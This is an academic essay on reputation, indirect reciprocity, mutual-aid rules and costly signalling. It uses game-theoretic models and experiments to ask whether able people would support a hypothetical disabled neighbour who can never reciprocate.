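Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, reviews the laboratory evidence, including an experiment he ran with Claus Wedekind. Eight groups of ten Swiss students played under pseudonyms, each student acting as donor six times and receiver six times. Donors could pay 2 francs to give 4 to a receiver who could not repay them. In seven of the eight groups, receivers who got money had better average scores than those who got nothing.

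A later experiment tested whether people use image scoring or good standing. Milinski and colleagues formed 23 groups of six players and added to each a seventh, whom they had secretly told to always refuse to help. Under good standing, refusing this player should not harm a player's reputation. But those who did so were themselves refused almost as often as image scoring predicts. The players seemed to expect this, since they made up for refusing the constant refuser by refusing others less often. Milinski's explanation is that good standing requires observers to know too much history. To judge a refusal, an observer has to know what the refused person had done earlier and to whom, and a single gap in that record can make the judgement impossible.

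If people do score this crudely, Ann takes a risk by refusing anyone, including Ben. But the other players had no reason to think the one who always refused was unable to give, so the experiment doesn't show how they would treat someone with a good excuse.

Charity comes closer to Ben's case, because the people who benefit are outside the group and will probably never help anyone in it. In *Donors to charity gain in both indirect reciprocity and political reputation* (2002), Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck let members of a group give money to one another and donate publicly to a well-known relief organisation. Those who donated received more money from the rest of the group, and the group was more likely to elect them to represent its interests. Outside the laboratory, Bereczkei, Birkas and Kerekes (2007) found that more people offered to help strangers in need when their group could see the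 offer, and that peers rated those who volunteered as more likeable and trustworthy.

Bystanders sometimes reward people for helping those who cannot reciprocate. They may do so partly because giving reveals something about the donor, such as reliability. They also have an obvious reason to excuse the people a relief organisation serves, since nobody expects famine victims to contribute to a game among students. A neighbour who has stopped contributing for unclear reasons may not be excused as readily.

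Help that depends on reputation also depends on others seeing it. In another experiment that Milinski reviews, 20 groups of six people contributed to a common pot under two names. Only one of the names carried over into a second game, in which players could reward one another. People contributed much more under that name.

Hitoshi Yamamoto's team at Rissho University studied how people judge someone's behaviour towards a third person whose public reputation conflicts with the judge's own experience of them. When the behaviour was a refusal to cooperate, people relied heavily on their own experience, according to Kyodo News' *「世間の評判」より「自分の経験」？* (2026). If this holds more widely, neighbours whom a man helped for years before he fell ill will resent anyone who neglects him, while a man disabled from birth will have fewer neighbours who feel this way.

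### Reputations for harm and for restraint

Onlookers can also reward cruelty. Spite is behaviour that leaves both the actor and the victim worse off, and *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* describes it as rare in animals but surprisingly common in humans. In *Evolution of spite through indirect reciprocity* (2004), Johnstone and Bshary show that it can persist if observers are less likely to attack individuals they have seen behaving spitefully. The actor loses something by harming the victim but benefits when others leave it alone. An agent that cannot fight back would be the safest victim, although harming it may not deter onlookers much.

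Reputation can also favor helping as a way to attract partners to exploit. *Indirect reciprocity in asymmetric interactions* (Johnstone and Bshary, 2007) models cleaner fish and clients that cannot retaliate but can watch a cleaner and stay away if it bites another client. A cleaner's temptation to bite switches between high and low. In the paper's equilibrium, cleaners bite when temptation is high and help when it is low, and clients avoid any cleaner they saw biting in the previous round. Cleaners help so that a client will approach later, when biting it may be more profitable.

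Reputation can give clients little protection. If temptation switches with probability 0.4 each round and clients notice three-quarters of the bites, the model's formulas imply that about 47% of approaches end in a bite. Clients still gain on average as long as the harm from a bite is less than 1.15 times the benefit of honest cleaning. For the cleaners' behaviour to be stable, the high temptation must be at least 4.8 times the low one plus 6.7 times what a cleaner loses by helping. A client that couldn't stay away would lose even this protection, since cleaners behave well only to attract clients.

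Bhui, Chudek and Henrich model a reputation for leaving others alone. They start from Yasawa Island in Fiji, where villagers cooperate closely but seldom give up anything of their own to punish others. A person who persistently fails to contribute to village affairs gets a bad reputation through gossip, and somebody may then steal his crops. The community would normally investigate a theft, but it ignores one when the victim has a bad reputation.

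In the model, people can steal from one another, and a thief gains much less than the victim loses. Stealing from someone with a good reputation gives the thief a bad one. Anyone can steal from a person with a bad reputation without consequences, and nobody notices when a person passes up a chance to steal. Self-interest is enough to make people punish thieves, because robbing them is profitable. Bhui and colleagues find that the threat of being robbed can limit exploitation when thieves gain little compared with what their victims lose.

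This model suits Ben better than most because inaction doesn't count against him. He can keep a good reputation without leaving his bed, as long as he doesn't steal. That reputation protects him from theft but doesn't bring him help. Bhui and colleagues argue that opportunities to exploit people, "particularly the old, weak, and injured", had to be under control before mutual aid could develop. To be protected, Ben must also start with a good reputation, which in the model means being liked enough, or having enough friends and allies, for others to care what happens to him. On Yasawa, his safety would also depend on villagers recognizing that he is unable, rather than unwilling, to join the communal work.

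### When observers disagree or make mistakes

In *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024) calculate how often observers can be wrong before reputation no longer supports cooperation. Everyone in their model watches every encounter but sometimes mistakes help for refusal or the reverse. In a population of 50 with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, cooperation can be an equilibrium if the chance that a given pair meets again is above about 1% when observers are wrong 1% of the time, and above about 8% when they are wrong 30% of the time. At an error rate of one third, the chance must exceed one third, the same threshold as without reputations. At slightly higher error rates, cooperation cannot be an equilibrium however likely the pair is to meet again.

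Those errors are random, so over time they affect everyone equally, but mistaking inability for refusal harms the same person every time. This happens even under rules designed to be forgiving. Penn Today describes research by Joshua Plotkin, Corina Tarnita, Sebastián Michel-Mata and colleagues on reputation when plenty of information is available. One rule from this work is to look at two of a person's actions and think well of them if either was good. An able person who fails to help once will usually pass, but Ben fails both times unless someone excuses him. The simulations in *Reputation or personal experience?* show that a tolerant strategy combining reputation with direct experience sustains cooperation under more social norms than reputation alone, especially when errors are common. But people who have only known Ben since he became disabled have no good experience of him to set against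 a bad reputation.

Disagreement is a separate problem from error. In *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, Murase and Hilbe (2024) distinguish models in which everyone agrees about each person's reputation from models in which opinions can differ. The leading eight norms come from models of the first kind. If Ann thinks Carl is bad and refuses to help him, a neighbour who thinks Carl is good will think badly of Ann, and the disagreement spreads.

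Yukari Jessica Tham and colleagues modelled observers who update their opinion of the recipient as well as the donor (Kobe University, 2026). Under the most effective rule for judging recipients, observers come to see anyone who receives help as good and anyone who is refused as bad. The researchers tested more than a million combinations of rules and found 61 that were both highly cooperative and evolutionarily stable, all of which included some judgement of the recipient.

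An able person who has lost her good name can win it back by helping someone, but Ben cannot help anyone, so his reputation would depend entirely on how others treat him. If one neighbour helps him, those who see it will think well of him and help him too. If one refuses, they may think badly of him and refuse too, and he can do nothing to stop it. Tham warns that judging people by how others treat them could contribute to exclusion and bullying, and says it remains to be tested whether people actually form reputations this way.

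## Rules under which bystanders punish neglect of the weak

Beyond thinking badly of people who turn Ben away, a community can make looking after him a duty and stop cooperating with anyone who neglects it. Suppose Ann and Carl are both strong, and each helps the other in every round of the donation game. Each must also spend an amount *w* per round on Ben, who can neither help nor harm them. If either skips any part of this, both stop helping for good.

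While they follow the rule, each earns *b* − *c* − *w* a round. If Ann breaks it she may as well break all of it, because the punishment is the same. She gets Carl's help one last time, worth *b*, and nothing afterwards. Following the rule is at least as good when (*b* − *c* − *w*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *b*, which simplifies to

*c* + *w* ≤ δ*b*

With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and δ = 0.9, *w* can be as high as 1.7, so Ann and Carl can each give up more to help Ben than to help each other. Ann takes care of Ben because Carl would otherwise stop helping her.

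Ann and Carl would both still do better with *w* = 0, earning 2 a round compared with 0.3 when *w* is 1.7. Neither can make this change alone, but together they can agree that neglecting Ben no longer counts as a lapse. They could even agree on this after Ann has neglected Ben. The rule would then require Carl to end a valuable partnership over something that did him no harm. He has a reason to end it only if he expects Ann to stop helping him too, and a short conversation could change that expectation. Ben's protection is therefore fragile when there are only two strong agents. A larger group would find such a conversation harder to arrange, and it may also have a way to punish that leaves the punishers with smaller losses.

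### The Mutual Aid Game

Sugden calls his model of the workmates' collections the Mutual Aid Game. In each round, one randomly chosen member of the group is sick, and the others pay into a collection for him if he is in good standing. A member who skips a payment he owes loses his good standing until he next makes one, but members who can never pay always keep theirs.

In a hypothetical group of 20 workers, two can never give. A gift takes 1 unit from the giver and is worth 3 to the sick worker. An able worker is sick in one round out of 20 and then receives 17 gifts worth 51, an average of 2.55 a round. If the group covers everyone, he gives in the other 19 rounds, which takes an average of 0.95 a round and leaves him 1.60 ahead. If the group leaves out the two who can never give, he gives in only 17 rounds and comes out 1.70 ahead, compared with 0 if there is no scheme.

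Suppose the group covers everyone, one of the two falls sick, and an able worker considers keeping his money. He would save 1, but if he never paid again he would lose 1.60 a round from the next round on, which is worth 1.6δ/(1 − δ) to him now. He does better to pay if δ is above 1/2.6, or about 0.38. The threshold is the same if he plans to skip only this collection, because he might fall sick before he has regained his standing. A scheme that leaves out the two needs a δ of 0.37, so including them requires hardly any more patience.

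The table shows what happens as the number of members who can never pay rises, with the group still at 20.

| Members who can never pay | Able worker's gain per round if all are covered | Gain if they are left out | Lowest δ at which covering all is self-enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.70 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

At δ = 0.9 the scheme can support 11 members who never contribute, more than half the group, but it fails with 12. As the number of such members grows, able workers gain more by excluding them. Excluding two gains an able worker 0.10 a round, and excluding 11 more than triples what he gets.

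### Who does the punishing

Punishing defectors benefits the whole group but usually requires some sacrifice from the punisher, so people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others can do better than those who punish (Henrich and Boyd 2001). Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem. It could easily undermine a rule that protects Ben, since a neighbour who fines Ann for neglecting him gains nothing from doing so.

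In Sugden's Mutual Aid Game, the punishers save money. If Carl skips a collection and then falls sick, his workmates punish him by not paying for him, and each keeps 1. Panchanathan and Boyd (2004), in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, use mutual aid in a similar way to support cooperation on a larger scale. *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, a published criticism, objects that their model leaves out second-order free riders. In Sugden's game, a member who accepted help but never gave any would lose his standing at the first collection he missed, so the rule that deals with ordinary shirkers also deals with him, provided his workmates know that he missed the collection.

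It's less obvious why the workmates should regard neglect of Ben as an offence. Ann loses 3 if Carl skips a collection for her, but nothing if he skips one for Ben. Sugden has a general explanation of how people come to feel they ought to follow an established rule. When someone harms another person by deliberately breaking a rule that everyone expected him to follow, the victim resents it, and bystanders who follow the rule themselves sympathise with the victim. Ben, like Hume's creatures, can't act on his resentment, but under this rule his workmates act on it for him.

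Able workers' sympathy therefore matters more when the victim is Ben. They already have a selfish reason to object when someone skips a collection for an able worker. They count skipping Ben's collection as equally bad only if they care about him or already have a rule that treats him the same as them.

### The Provider-Recipient Game

Philosophers have argued about such rules because of justice as mutual advantage, the theory that justice consists of rules that everyone gains by following together. The vulnerability objection is that the theory would deny justice to the people who most need it, because others gain nothing by including them. Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, replies that the objection assumes only people who contribute can have a claim to a share. He thinks the theory can do without this requirement and offers a game to prove it.

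Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, describes the version in Vanderschraaf's later book, *Strategic Justice*. Members meet in new pairs each round, and chance assigns their roles. One role is the provider, who produces something of value. If the provider's partner is inactive that round, the provider alone decides how to divide the good (a dictator game). An active partner can reject the provider's offer, in which case neither gets anything (an ultimatum game).

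A record of past behaviour connects the rounds. Members are innocent as long as they have always offered half to innocent partners, and guilty if they have ever offered an innocent partner less. Providers must give half to an innocent partner and nothing to a guilty one. Active recipients accept any offer from an innocent provider and reject every offer from a guilty one.

Suppose Ann is the provider and her partner is inactive. She could keep the whole good, because her partner can't object. But from then on, providers would give her nothing, and active recipients would destroy whatever she produced rather than let her have part of it. She would keep what she produced only when she met another inactive partner. The threat therefore works only if there are enough active members to carry it out. Unlike Sugden's workmates, they may lose something by doing so, since a recipient who rejects a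 guilty provider's generous offer gives up his own share.

Everyone in the game is inactive some of the time, so everyone sometimes benefits from the rule of equal sharing with all recipients. Vanderschraaf considers a member with the worst possible luck in partners, who meets an inactive recipient every time he is the provider. If providers had to share only with active recipients, he could keep everything he produced, but he would get nothing while he was inactive. He is still better off under equal sharing with all recipients if he is inactive more than 29.29% of the time.

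This figure is the share of his own time that this unlucky member must spend inactive before the rule benefits him overall. It isn't the largest proportion of disabled people that a society could support. We also can't infer from it whether he would want to share with someone who is always inactive, which is the case the vulnerability objection is about.

In Vanderschraaf's game, sharing with everyone can be an equilibrium, and most members prefer it to sharing only with active people. But Eriksson points out that members could instead share with everyone except the permanently inactive. Members who are only sometimes inactive would prefer this third rule, because they would still receive help in their inactive periods and the goods would be divided among fewer people. The game gives them no reason to prefer sharing with everyone to this rule.

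### Would the able agree to include them?

Some defenders of justice as mutual advantage accept that it excludes agents too weak to reciprocate. In a passage that Sugden quotes from *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier wrote that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

Stark (2009), in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, explains why theories based on bargaining tend to give nothing to people whose agreement isn't needed. In her example, Marty and Mary will get $100 if they can agree on how to divide it. Mary doesn't much care whether she gets anything, so she can hold out for $75. Marty is desperate and accepts $25. He gets something despite his weak position because Mary can't have the money without his agreement. A third person whose agreement wasn't needed would get nothing, however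 desperate he was.

Vanderschraaf would avoid this result by asking people to contribute only if they can. Eriksson replies that self-interested contributors have no reason to adopt that requirement. She accepts that the right punishments could make them share with people who can never contribute, but they would first have to agree to those punishments. If they can tell who will never contribute, they gain by leaving those people out. In the example with 20 workers, including them would mean accepting 1.60 instead of 1.70.

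She also considers several ways in which disabled people might be contributors. Someone who can't walk may be able to do most jobs in a town that has ramps, and rehabilitation can enable other people to work. But self-interested people would pay for ramps or rehabilitation only if they expected to get back more than they spent. Another suggestion is that people contribute by obeying the law. This gives others a reason to provide for someone who could do a lot of damage by breaking it, so it depends on an ability to punish that a severely disabled person may lack. Each of these arguments shows that some more people contribute, but even together they leave some people out. Eriksson (2024) still thinks no reply has solved the problem.

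Part of the disagreement is about how much a defender has to prove. Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, separates three objections. The first is that rules of mutual advantage can't protect the vulnerable, which a single working model such as Vanderschraaf's answers. The second is that they don't guarantee protection. A critic who believes that justice requires equal basic concern for everyone in all relevant situations won't be satisfied with a game in which the vulnerable do well in some of them. Van Schoelandt concedes that the theory can't offer a guarantee, and says its defenders must argue that this is too much to demand. The third objection is that protection is improbable, which he leaves to future research.

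The third complaint is the important one for the question of what selection produces. Models of the kind Vanderschraaf and Sugden use show that protection is possible, and whether justice demands a guarantee is a moral question. The remaining questions are how a group would come to have the inclusive rule and whether it would keep it.

Sugden agrees with Eriksson that the able gain nothing by including people who can never pay, but he doesn't think this matters much. In his account, the workmates include them by stretching an existing rule or out of humanity, not through a bargain. He cites Hume's remark that a general rule "reaches beyond those instances, from which it arose". Once everyone follows the wider rule, self-interest is enough to keep each of them paying, and Sugden sees no need to ask for more.

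Sugden also points out that Hume took obligations to the weak seriously, though he didn't call them obligations of justice. In Hume's Britain the law required every parish to support destitute inhabitants and care for pauper children. Parishes funded this with local property taxes, which people had to pay even if they felt no sympathy for orphans. Sugden suggests that Hume may have seen these laws as giving legal form to a duty people already felt. If so, the laws developed much as the rule does in Sugden's workmates example, where it starts from humane feeling and is maintained by enforcement.

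This explains how a group could come to cover everyone, but not why the group wouldn't later notice that it could save money by covering fewer people.

### Punishment can stabilise almost anything

Ben's welfare doesn't appear in the condition *c* + *w* ≤ δ*b*. The rule would be just as stable if it required Ann and Carl each to destroy *w* every round, or to spend it on harming Ben, as long as each expected the other to stop cooperating after a lapse.

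Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, show that if enough people punish those who break a rule, and also punish those who fail to punish, each person does best to follow the rule, whatever it requires. Gintis (2001), in *The Puzzle of Prosociality*, likewise finds that norms can be stable even when they make both the individual and the group worse off.

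This weakens any argument that starts from the stability of a rule protecting the weak, because a rule that ignores or persecutes them can also be self-enforcing. Vanderschraaf runs into a version of the same problem. Once he drops the requirement to contribute, he finds that his theory might also require people to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some nonhuman creatures. He concludes that the theory's real difficulty is that it threatens to include too much. Since punishment can support either very wide or very narrow protection, we need to know what makes one rule replace another to predict which a community will have.

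An established rule is hard to replace from within. Suppose some of the 18 able workers secretly agree to stop paying for the two who can never pay, but keep paying for everyone else. The other able workers still follow the inclusive rule, so after each collection the plotters skip, they refuse to help the plotters until they next pay for someone the others regard as in good standing. At δ = 0.9, the plotters gain only if at least 16 of the 18 join, even though all the able workers would gain if everyone abandoned the inclusive rule at once.

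The scheme would not, however, stop the able workers from meeting, comparing payoffs of 1.60 and 1.70, and openly voting to all change the rule on the same day. The inclusive rule is therefore less secure where people periodically renegotiate it with only their own payoffs in mind than where they treat it as settled.

It is just as hard to move the other way. In a group that leaves the two out, a member who starts supporting them ends up with less, and nobody rewards him for it. Unless the reformers persuade enough others to punish neglect, they continue to bear the loss themselves. So a community's current rule may depend largely on which one it started with, and two otherwise similar communities could treat their weakest members very differently for a long time.

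### What could favour the inclusive rule

In the basic example, the exclusive rule is ahead by only 0.10 a round, so a fairly small advantage for the other rule could reverse the result.

One such advantage is that the group doesn't have to work out who will never be able to reciprocate. If it can't tell these people from those who are temporarily ill, it must cover both or neither, and covering both is far better for the able workers. Even if it can tell them apart, checking isn't worthwhile if it takes more than 0.10 a round from each able worker. Mistakes can also make checking worse than covering everyone. If the check correctly excludes the two but also turns away a fraction *e* of able workers when they fall sick, the gain from the exclusive rule is 1.70 × (1 − *e*), which is less than the 1.60 from covering everyone once *e* is above about 6%.

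A group might easily make that many mistakes about people with bad backs or depression, but not about someone who has been unable to work since birth. Eriksson thinks it is usually rather easy to identify people with permanent and severe disabilities. But she also suggests that over evolutionary time it wasn't worth keeping track of who was permanently unable, who could contribute in some other way and who was only ill, and that this may be why people generally believe in sharing with the vulnerable. The two claims are compatible if permanently disabled people were rare. In a group where only one member in 200 could never contribute, leaving that member out would save the others about 0.005 a round, and even a small effort to keep track would outweigh that saving.

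The group would still have to distinguish people who can't contribute from people who won't. An able worker who passed for permanently unable would save 0.95 a round and lose nothing. The argument therefore works best for conditions that are plainly real but have an uncertain outcome. If a man crushes his hand, his workmates can see that he can't work this month, but they can't tell whether he will ever work again.

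Able workers may also want the inclusive rule for their own protection. Suppose each has a chance *h* per round of becoming permanently unable to work, and new recruits keep the numbers at 18 and two. A worker who loses his ability then gives nothing and receives 18 gifts whenever he is sick, which is worth an average of 2.7 a round. At δ = 0.9 this comes to 27 from that point on, compared with nothing under the exclusive rule. For an able worker, this protection outweighs the extra 0.10 a round if 0.9 × 27 × *h* is more than 0.10, or *h* is above about one in 240.

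Workmates could also keep the rule for this reason in an open vote. After an accident, they could save money by no longer supporting the injured man. But those who can still work face the same risk next month, and if they abandon him they can hardly expect better treatment themselves. Van Schoelandt similarly argues that because justice includes fulfilling contracts, it must include making private insurance companies pay out. A sick customer may be unable to punish the company, but courts can do it for him.

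However, workers who fear an accident can protect themselves with a narrower rule that covers people who contributed while they were able and leaves out those who never could. Eriksson notes that this sort of social insurance might cover people who become disabled later in life, depending on what self-interested contributors would agree to. A roofer who loses the use of his legs at forty would be covered, but a man disabled from birth would not, because no able worker risks having been born disabled.

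The philosopher John Rawls removed this difference by assumption. He asked which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own talents or position in society. Someone who doesn't know whether he can work has a selfish reason to provide for those who can't. But as Stark points out, Rawls imposed this ignorance because he thought it was fair, and real workers mostly know what they can do. Rawls also assumed that all members of society are fully capable of cooperating, and set aside the question of what justice requires for those who aren't.

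Competition between groups is another possible source of selection. A group with a good rule might grow faster than its neighbours, or its neighbours might copy it. Gintis notes that in biological models altruism can persist only through selection between groups, and that the conditions for this are rarely met. One reason is that migration tends to even out genetic differences between groups. Differences in custom can last longer, giving groups time to compete, if each group punishes newcomers who don't follow its rules.

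This kind of competition clearly favours some scheme over none. Whether it favours covering everyone depends on what makes a group successful. If groups succeed through the wealth or strength of their able members, the exclusive group in the example has the advantage, because its 18 able workers gain 30.6 a round between them, compared with 28.8 in the inclusive group. If everyone's welfare counts, the inclusive group is ahead by 34.2 to 30.6, because the two members who can never contribute gain 5.4 and the others give up only 1.8. But it's hard to see how the welfare of people who can't work, fight or contribute would by itself help their group to outcompete another.

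The inclusive group would come out ahead only if its rule benefited the able members in some other way. Perhaps workers take more risks for a group they trust not to drop them, or prefer to join one that has never dropped anybody. In the example, each able member would need to gain more than 0.10 a round from such effects.

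## Helping the weak in order to be chosen as a partner

Fines and lost standing require somebody to act against Ann when she neglects Ben. Ann might also help Ben because it makes her more attractive as a partner. Suppose Carl is looking for a business partner and notices that Ann looks after Ben. If he takes this as a sign that she would be a good one, he will pick her over her rivals. She then gains from helping Ben, although Ben can give her nothing.

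*The benefits of being seen to help others* (Roberts, Raihani and colleagues, 2021) calls this reputation-based partner choice and says that researchers have confused it with indirect reciprocity. In indirect reciprocity, an observer gives something up to repay the helper, whereas Carl gives up nothing because he picks whoever suits him best. Donors in the charity experiment by Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck seem to have gained in both ways, since other players gave them money and preferred them as representatives.

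The difference matters to Ben because, under stern judging, Ann loses her good reputation by helping him if the neighbours have classed him as bad. Carl only wants to know what sort of partner Ann would be, so Ben's record need not count against her. Carl also needs no extra incentive to reward her, so there is no second-order free-rider problem. But nobody will pick Ben himself. Roberts and colleagues expect the most helpful people to pair off with one another, and Ben benefits only if they compete for partners by helping people like him.

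### What makes help a reliable signal

Carl can learn something from Ann's help only if a worse partner would not have given it. Suppose helping Ben costs an able person 1 and a less able person 4, perhaps because the less able person has little food to spare. Being chosen as a partner is worth 2 to either of them. The able person helps and comes out 1 ahead. The less able person would end up 2 behind, so he doesn't help, and Carl can safely treat help as a sign of ability. If *c* is the cost to the able, *C* the cost to the less able and *v* the value of being chosen, the condition is

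*c* < *v* < *C*

Economists and biologists call this a costly signal, but it is reliable because able people give up less by helping than less able people do, and they may give up very little. Roberts and colleagues prefer the term "honest signalling" for this reason.

In *Costly Signaling and Cooperation*, Gintis, Smith and Bowles (2001) show that *v* depends on the share of people who are able. In their model, everyone picks an ally at random from those who helped, and each choice is worth, say, 1 to the person picked. If half the group is able, each helper attracts two people on average, so *v* is 2. If only one person in five is able, each helper attracts five people. The less able would then gain by helping too, even if they lost 4 by it, and helping would no longer distinguish the able. If everyone is able, *v* falls to 1 and helping brings no net gain. With these numbers, honest signalling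 works when more than a quarter of the group, but not all of it, is able.

Ann now gains 1 by helping Ben instead of leaving him out, whereas the able members of Sugden's group of workmates always lost a little by including people who could never contribute. Selection can therefore favour helping someone who cannot return the help, provided that people already choose partners by how helpful they are.

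If people don't choose partners on that basis, Ann loses 1 by helping, and while nobody helps, choosers can't use helping as a guide. Gintis and colleagues find that a population without signalling is stable too. They suggest several ways signalling could still begin. A few signallers and a few attentive choosers might arise together by chance, or signalling might start among relatives. Some able individuals may also benefit from helping even when nobody is watching. Helping would then spread among them anyway, and choosers could learn to use it as a guide.

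### How reciprocity could start the process

Lotem, Fishman and Stone (2003), in *From reciprocity to unconditional altruism through signalling benefits*, argue that unconditional altruism can start from ordinary reciprocity. At first, individuals in good condition help those who return favours, while those in poor condition help less because helping is harder for them. Nobody is helping to show off yet, but helping already indicates who is in good condition. Observers can use this information outside the exchange of favours, for example when they choose a mate.

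Once observers prefer helpers as partners, helping can bring benefits from individuals other than the recipient. An able individual who turns away someone unable to reciprocate avoids the fitness loss from helping but misses a chance to impress observers. If that chance is worth more than the loss avoided, able individuals do best to help everyone. In Johnstone and Bshary's summary, helping those who cannot reciprocate advertises the helper's condition and attracts partners who can.

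In the earlier example with phenotypic defectors, a discriminator saved up to 0.1 a round by refusing to help the one recipient in ten who could never reciprocate. If each act of help also attracts partners worth 2, the incentive reverses. Each refusal saves 1 but forgoes 2, so the discriminator does 0.1 a round worse than someone who helps everybody.

Unconditional help is also more stable here than in the models of pure reciprocity, where it allowed refusers to spread. An able individual who stops helping loses his appeal to observers as a partner, even if the people he refuses go on helping him.

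However, this argument works only if each further act of help adds to the helper's appeal. If Carl has already watched Ann carry food to three able neighbours, he knows that she is in good condition, and he may learn little from a fourth delivery, to Ben. The delivery matters more if Carl is looking for the most generous of several competing candidates. Biologists call this competitive helping, because a helper's appeal depends on how much she gives compared with her rivals.

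### From generous to kind to the weak

Ann could also impress Carl by helping an able neighbour, who might return the favour. Helping Ben is the better choice for her only if the extra appeal it gives her to Carl is worth more than the chance of a returned favour.

Helping those too weak to reciprocate may make someone more likely to be chosen as a partner, because such help is harder to explain by self-interest. Suppose half of all people help anyone in need, and the other half help mainly when they expect something back. Both groups help people who can repay them, so an observer who sees such help can't tell which group the helper belongs to. But if the self-interested half help people who cannot repay them only one time in five, then five out of six people seen giving such help belong to the generous half. Real observers seem to reason in a similar way. Raihani and Power (2021) report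 in *No good deed goes unpunished* that people put more trust in someone who cooperated in an apparently one-off encounter than in someone who expected to meet the same partner again.

But self-interested people can also work out that Carl is watching. If they all start helping Ben in public, only half of those who help him are generous, so Carl does no better by choosing a helper than by choosing at random. Helping remains a sign of generosity only if generous people find it easier than self-interested people do or gain more from being chosen.

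The second possibility is realistic. *Altruism, Partner Choice, and Fixed-Cost Signaling* (Zultan, 2008) shows that a signal can be reliable even if everyone must give up the same amount to send it, because people who will keep cooperating gain more from a long relationship. In the earlier tit-for-tat example, a partnership was worth 20 to a reliable partner and only 3 to a cheat, so giving away 5 in public is worthwhile only for the reliable partner. Ben would be glad to receive the 5, but the signal would work just as well if Ann gave it to a rich man or threw it away.

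How much Ben's weakness matters depends on what Carl wants to find out. If he wants a rich or strong ally, he learns as much from seeing Ann give a feast for her able friends as from seeing her help Ben. If he is worried about what will happen when he is ill himself, he learns much more from how she treats Ben. This is the banker's paradox again, since Carl would like a partner who will stay when he has nothing to offer, and he can hardly test this by watching Ann with people who are well. He learns most if Ben used to be her partner and she still looks after him now that he can't work. Helping a man who has never been able to work doesn't show this loyalty, though it may still show that she is kind.

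Helping the weak does not always make the helper a more attractive partner. The help may show only how much the helper values that particular recipient. *Cooperating to show that you care* develops this idea. Helping may also take time away from the observer. If Ann spends every evening helping Ben, Carl may prefer a partner with more time for him. Raihani and Power cite research in which US residents generally judged people more harshly for helping strangers instead of their own families.

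### Why help rather than waste?

Gintis and colleagues point out that the conditions for honest signalling are the same whether the recipient's benefit is positive, zero or negative. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (2026) finds the same in a model where people contribute to a common project to win trust. Contributions can persist even if they benefit nobody, as with some displays of loyalty. People do signal in wasteful and harmful ways. Gintis and colleagues mention the Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest, who destroyed property at some competitive feasts, and note that a man can show his strength by bullying members of his own group. Roberts and colleagues see a weakness in signalling theory because it doesn't predict whether people will signal by helping others or by wasting resources.

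Gintis and colleagues give several reasons why signals might still take the form of help. One is that a person who is generous in public may also be generous to her allies, which would make her a better partner than someone who merely burns money. This could protect Ben, as long as choosers believe that someone who is kind to him will also be kind to them.

They also suggest that choosers may prefer whoever has benefited them most, which involves no sacrifice if the candidates are otherwise equal. But it gives Ann a reason to take her gifts to Carl instead of Ben.

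Help may also attract a bigger audience than waste does. If only a quarter of Ann's possible partners hear about what she did, her average benefit from being chosen falls from 2 to 0.5, which is less than the 1 she gives up by helping. A feast is a good way to advertise because free food draws a crowd, but washing and feeding a bedridden man happens indoors, with few witnesses.

Finally, groups whose members signal by helping may outcompete groups whose members signal by wasting things. This explains a general tendency towards useful signals better than it explains care for people like Ben. A group's success in war or trade depends mainly on its able members, so signals that feed or defend those members should help the group more.

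### Helping without counting the cost

A partner who always calculates before helping is risky to rely on. Suppose Ann gets 3 a round from her partnership with Carl. She loses 1 by helping him in nine rounds out of ten, but 15 in the tenth, when he is in serious trouble. Her average loss is 2.4, so she gains 0.6 a round by always helping. With δ = 0.9, the future of the partnership is worth 5.4 to her, so if she checks first and finds that she would lose 15 by helping, she does better to abandon him.

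Carl can avoid this by leaving any partner who checks. If Ann checks, she then loses the 5.4 and saves, on average, at most the 2.4 she would have given up that round, so she does best to help without looking. She will sometimes give up 15 to keep a partnership worth 5.4 to her, but her willingness to do so makes her acceptable as a partner.

Jordan, Hoffman, Nowak and Rand (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested whether people behave this way. In one experiment, participants could find out exactly what helping would cost them before deciding whether to help. In another, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, people were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they made the decision. Observers trusted uncalculating helpers more than those who calculated, and the uncalculating helpers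 were in fact more trustworthy.

This could benefit Ben if the habit is general, because someone who has learned not to ask what they will lose by helping may also not ask whether the recipient can repay. Roberts and colleagues note that people can reasonably infer future behaviour from past help if changing one's behaviour itself has a disadvantage. Ann might then keep helping Ben when nobody is looking, because if she helped only when watched, she would have to keep track of who was watching and might get caught.

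The experiments don't show that the habit extends to helping those who can't reciprocate, because they hid how much helping would require of the helper but not whether the recipient could return the help. Ann could ignore how much time each visit to Ben takes and still notice that he will never do anything for her.

Rewarding people for helping without calculating can also make their help less effective. Raihani and Power report that observers think less of donors who choose a charity for its cost-effectiveness than of donors moved by empathy. People also praise donations of time more than donations of money, even though they recognise that giving time is often less efficient. Ann may look kinder if she nurses Ben herself, even though he might get better care from a nurse she paid.

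### Experiments on competitive helping

Roberts and colleagues say that evidence for partner choice should show that people help more when potential partners can see them, and that bigger helpers are more likely to be chosen and end up better off overall. Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun (2024), in *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, describe the design of a well-known test by Pat Barclay and Robb Willer. Two people each gave between 0 and 10 dollars to a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. A third person then played the same game with one of them. People gave more when the third person knew their contributions and could choose between them, but not when the third person knew the contributions and had no choice. In a similar experiment by Herrmann and colleagues, eight-year-olds shared more when another child might choose them,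 but five-year-olds did not.

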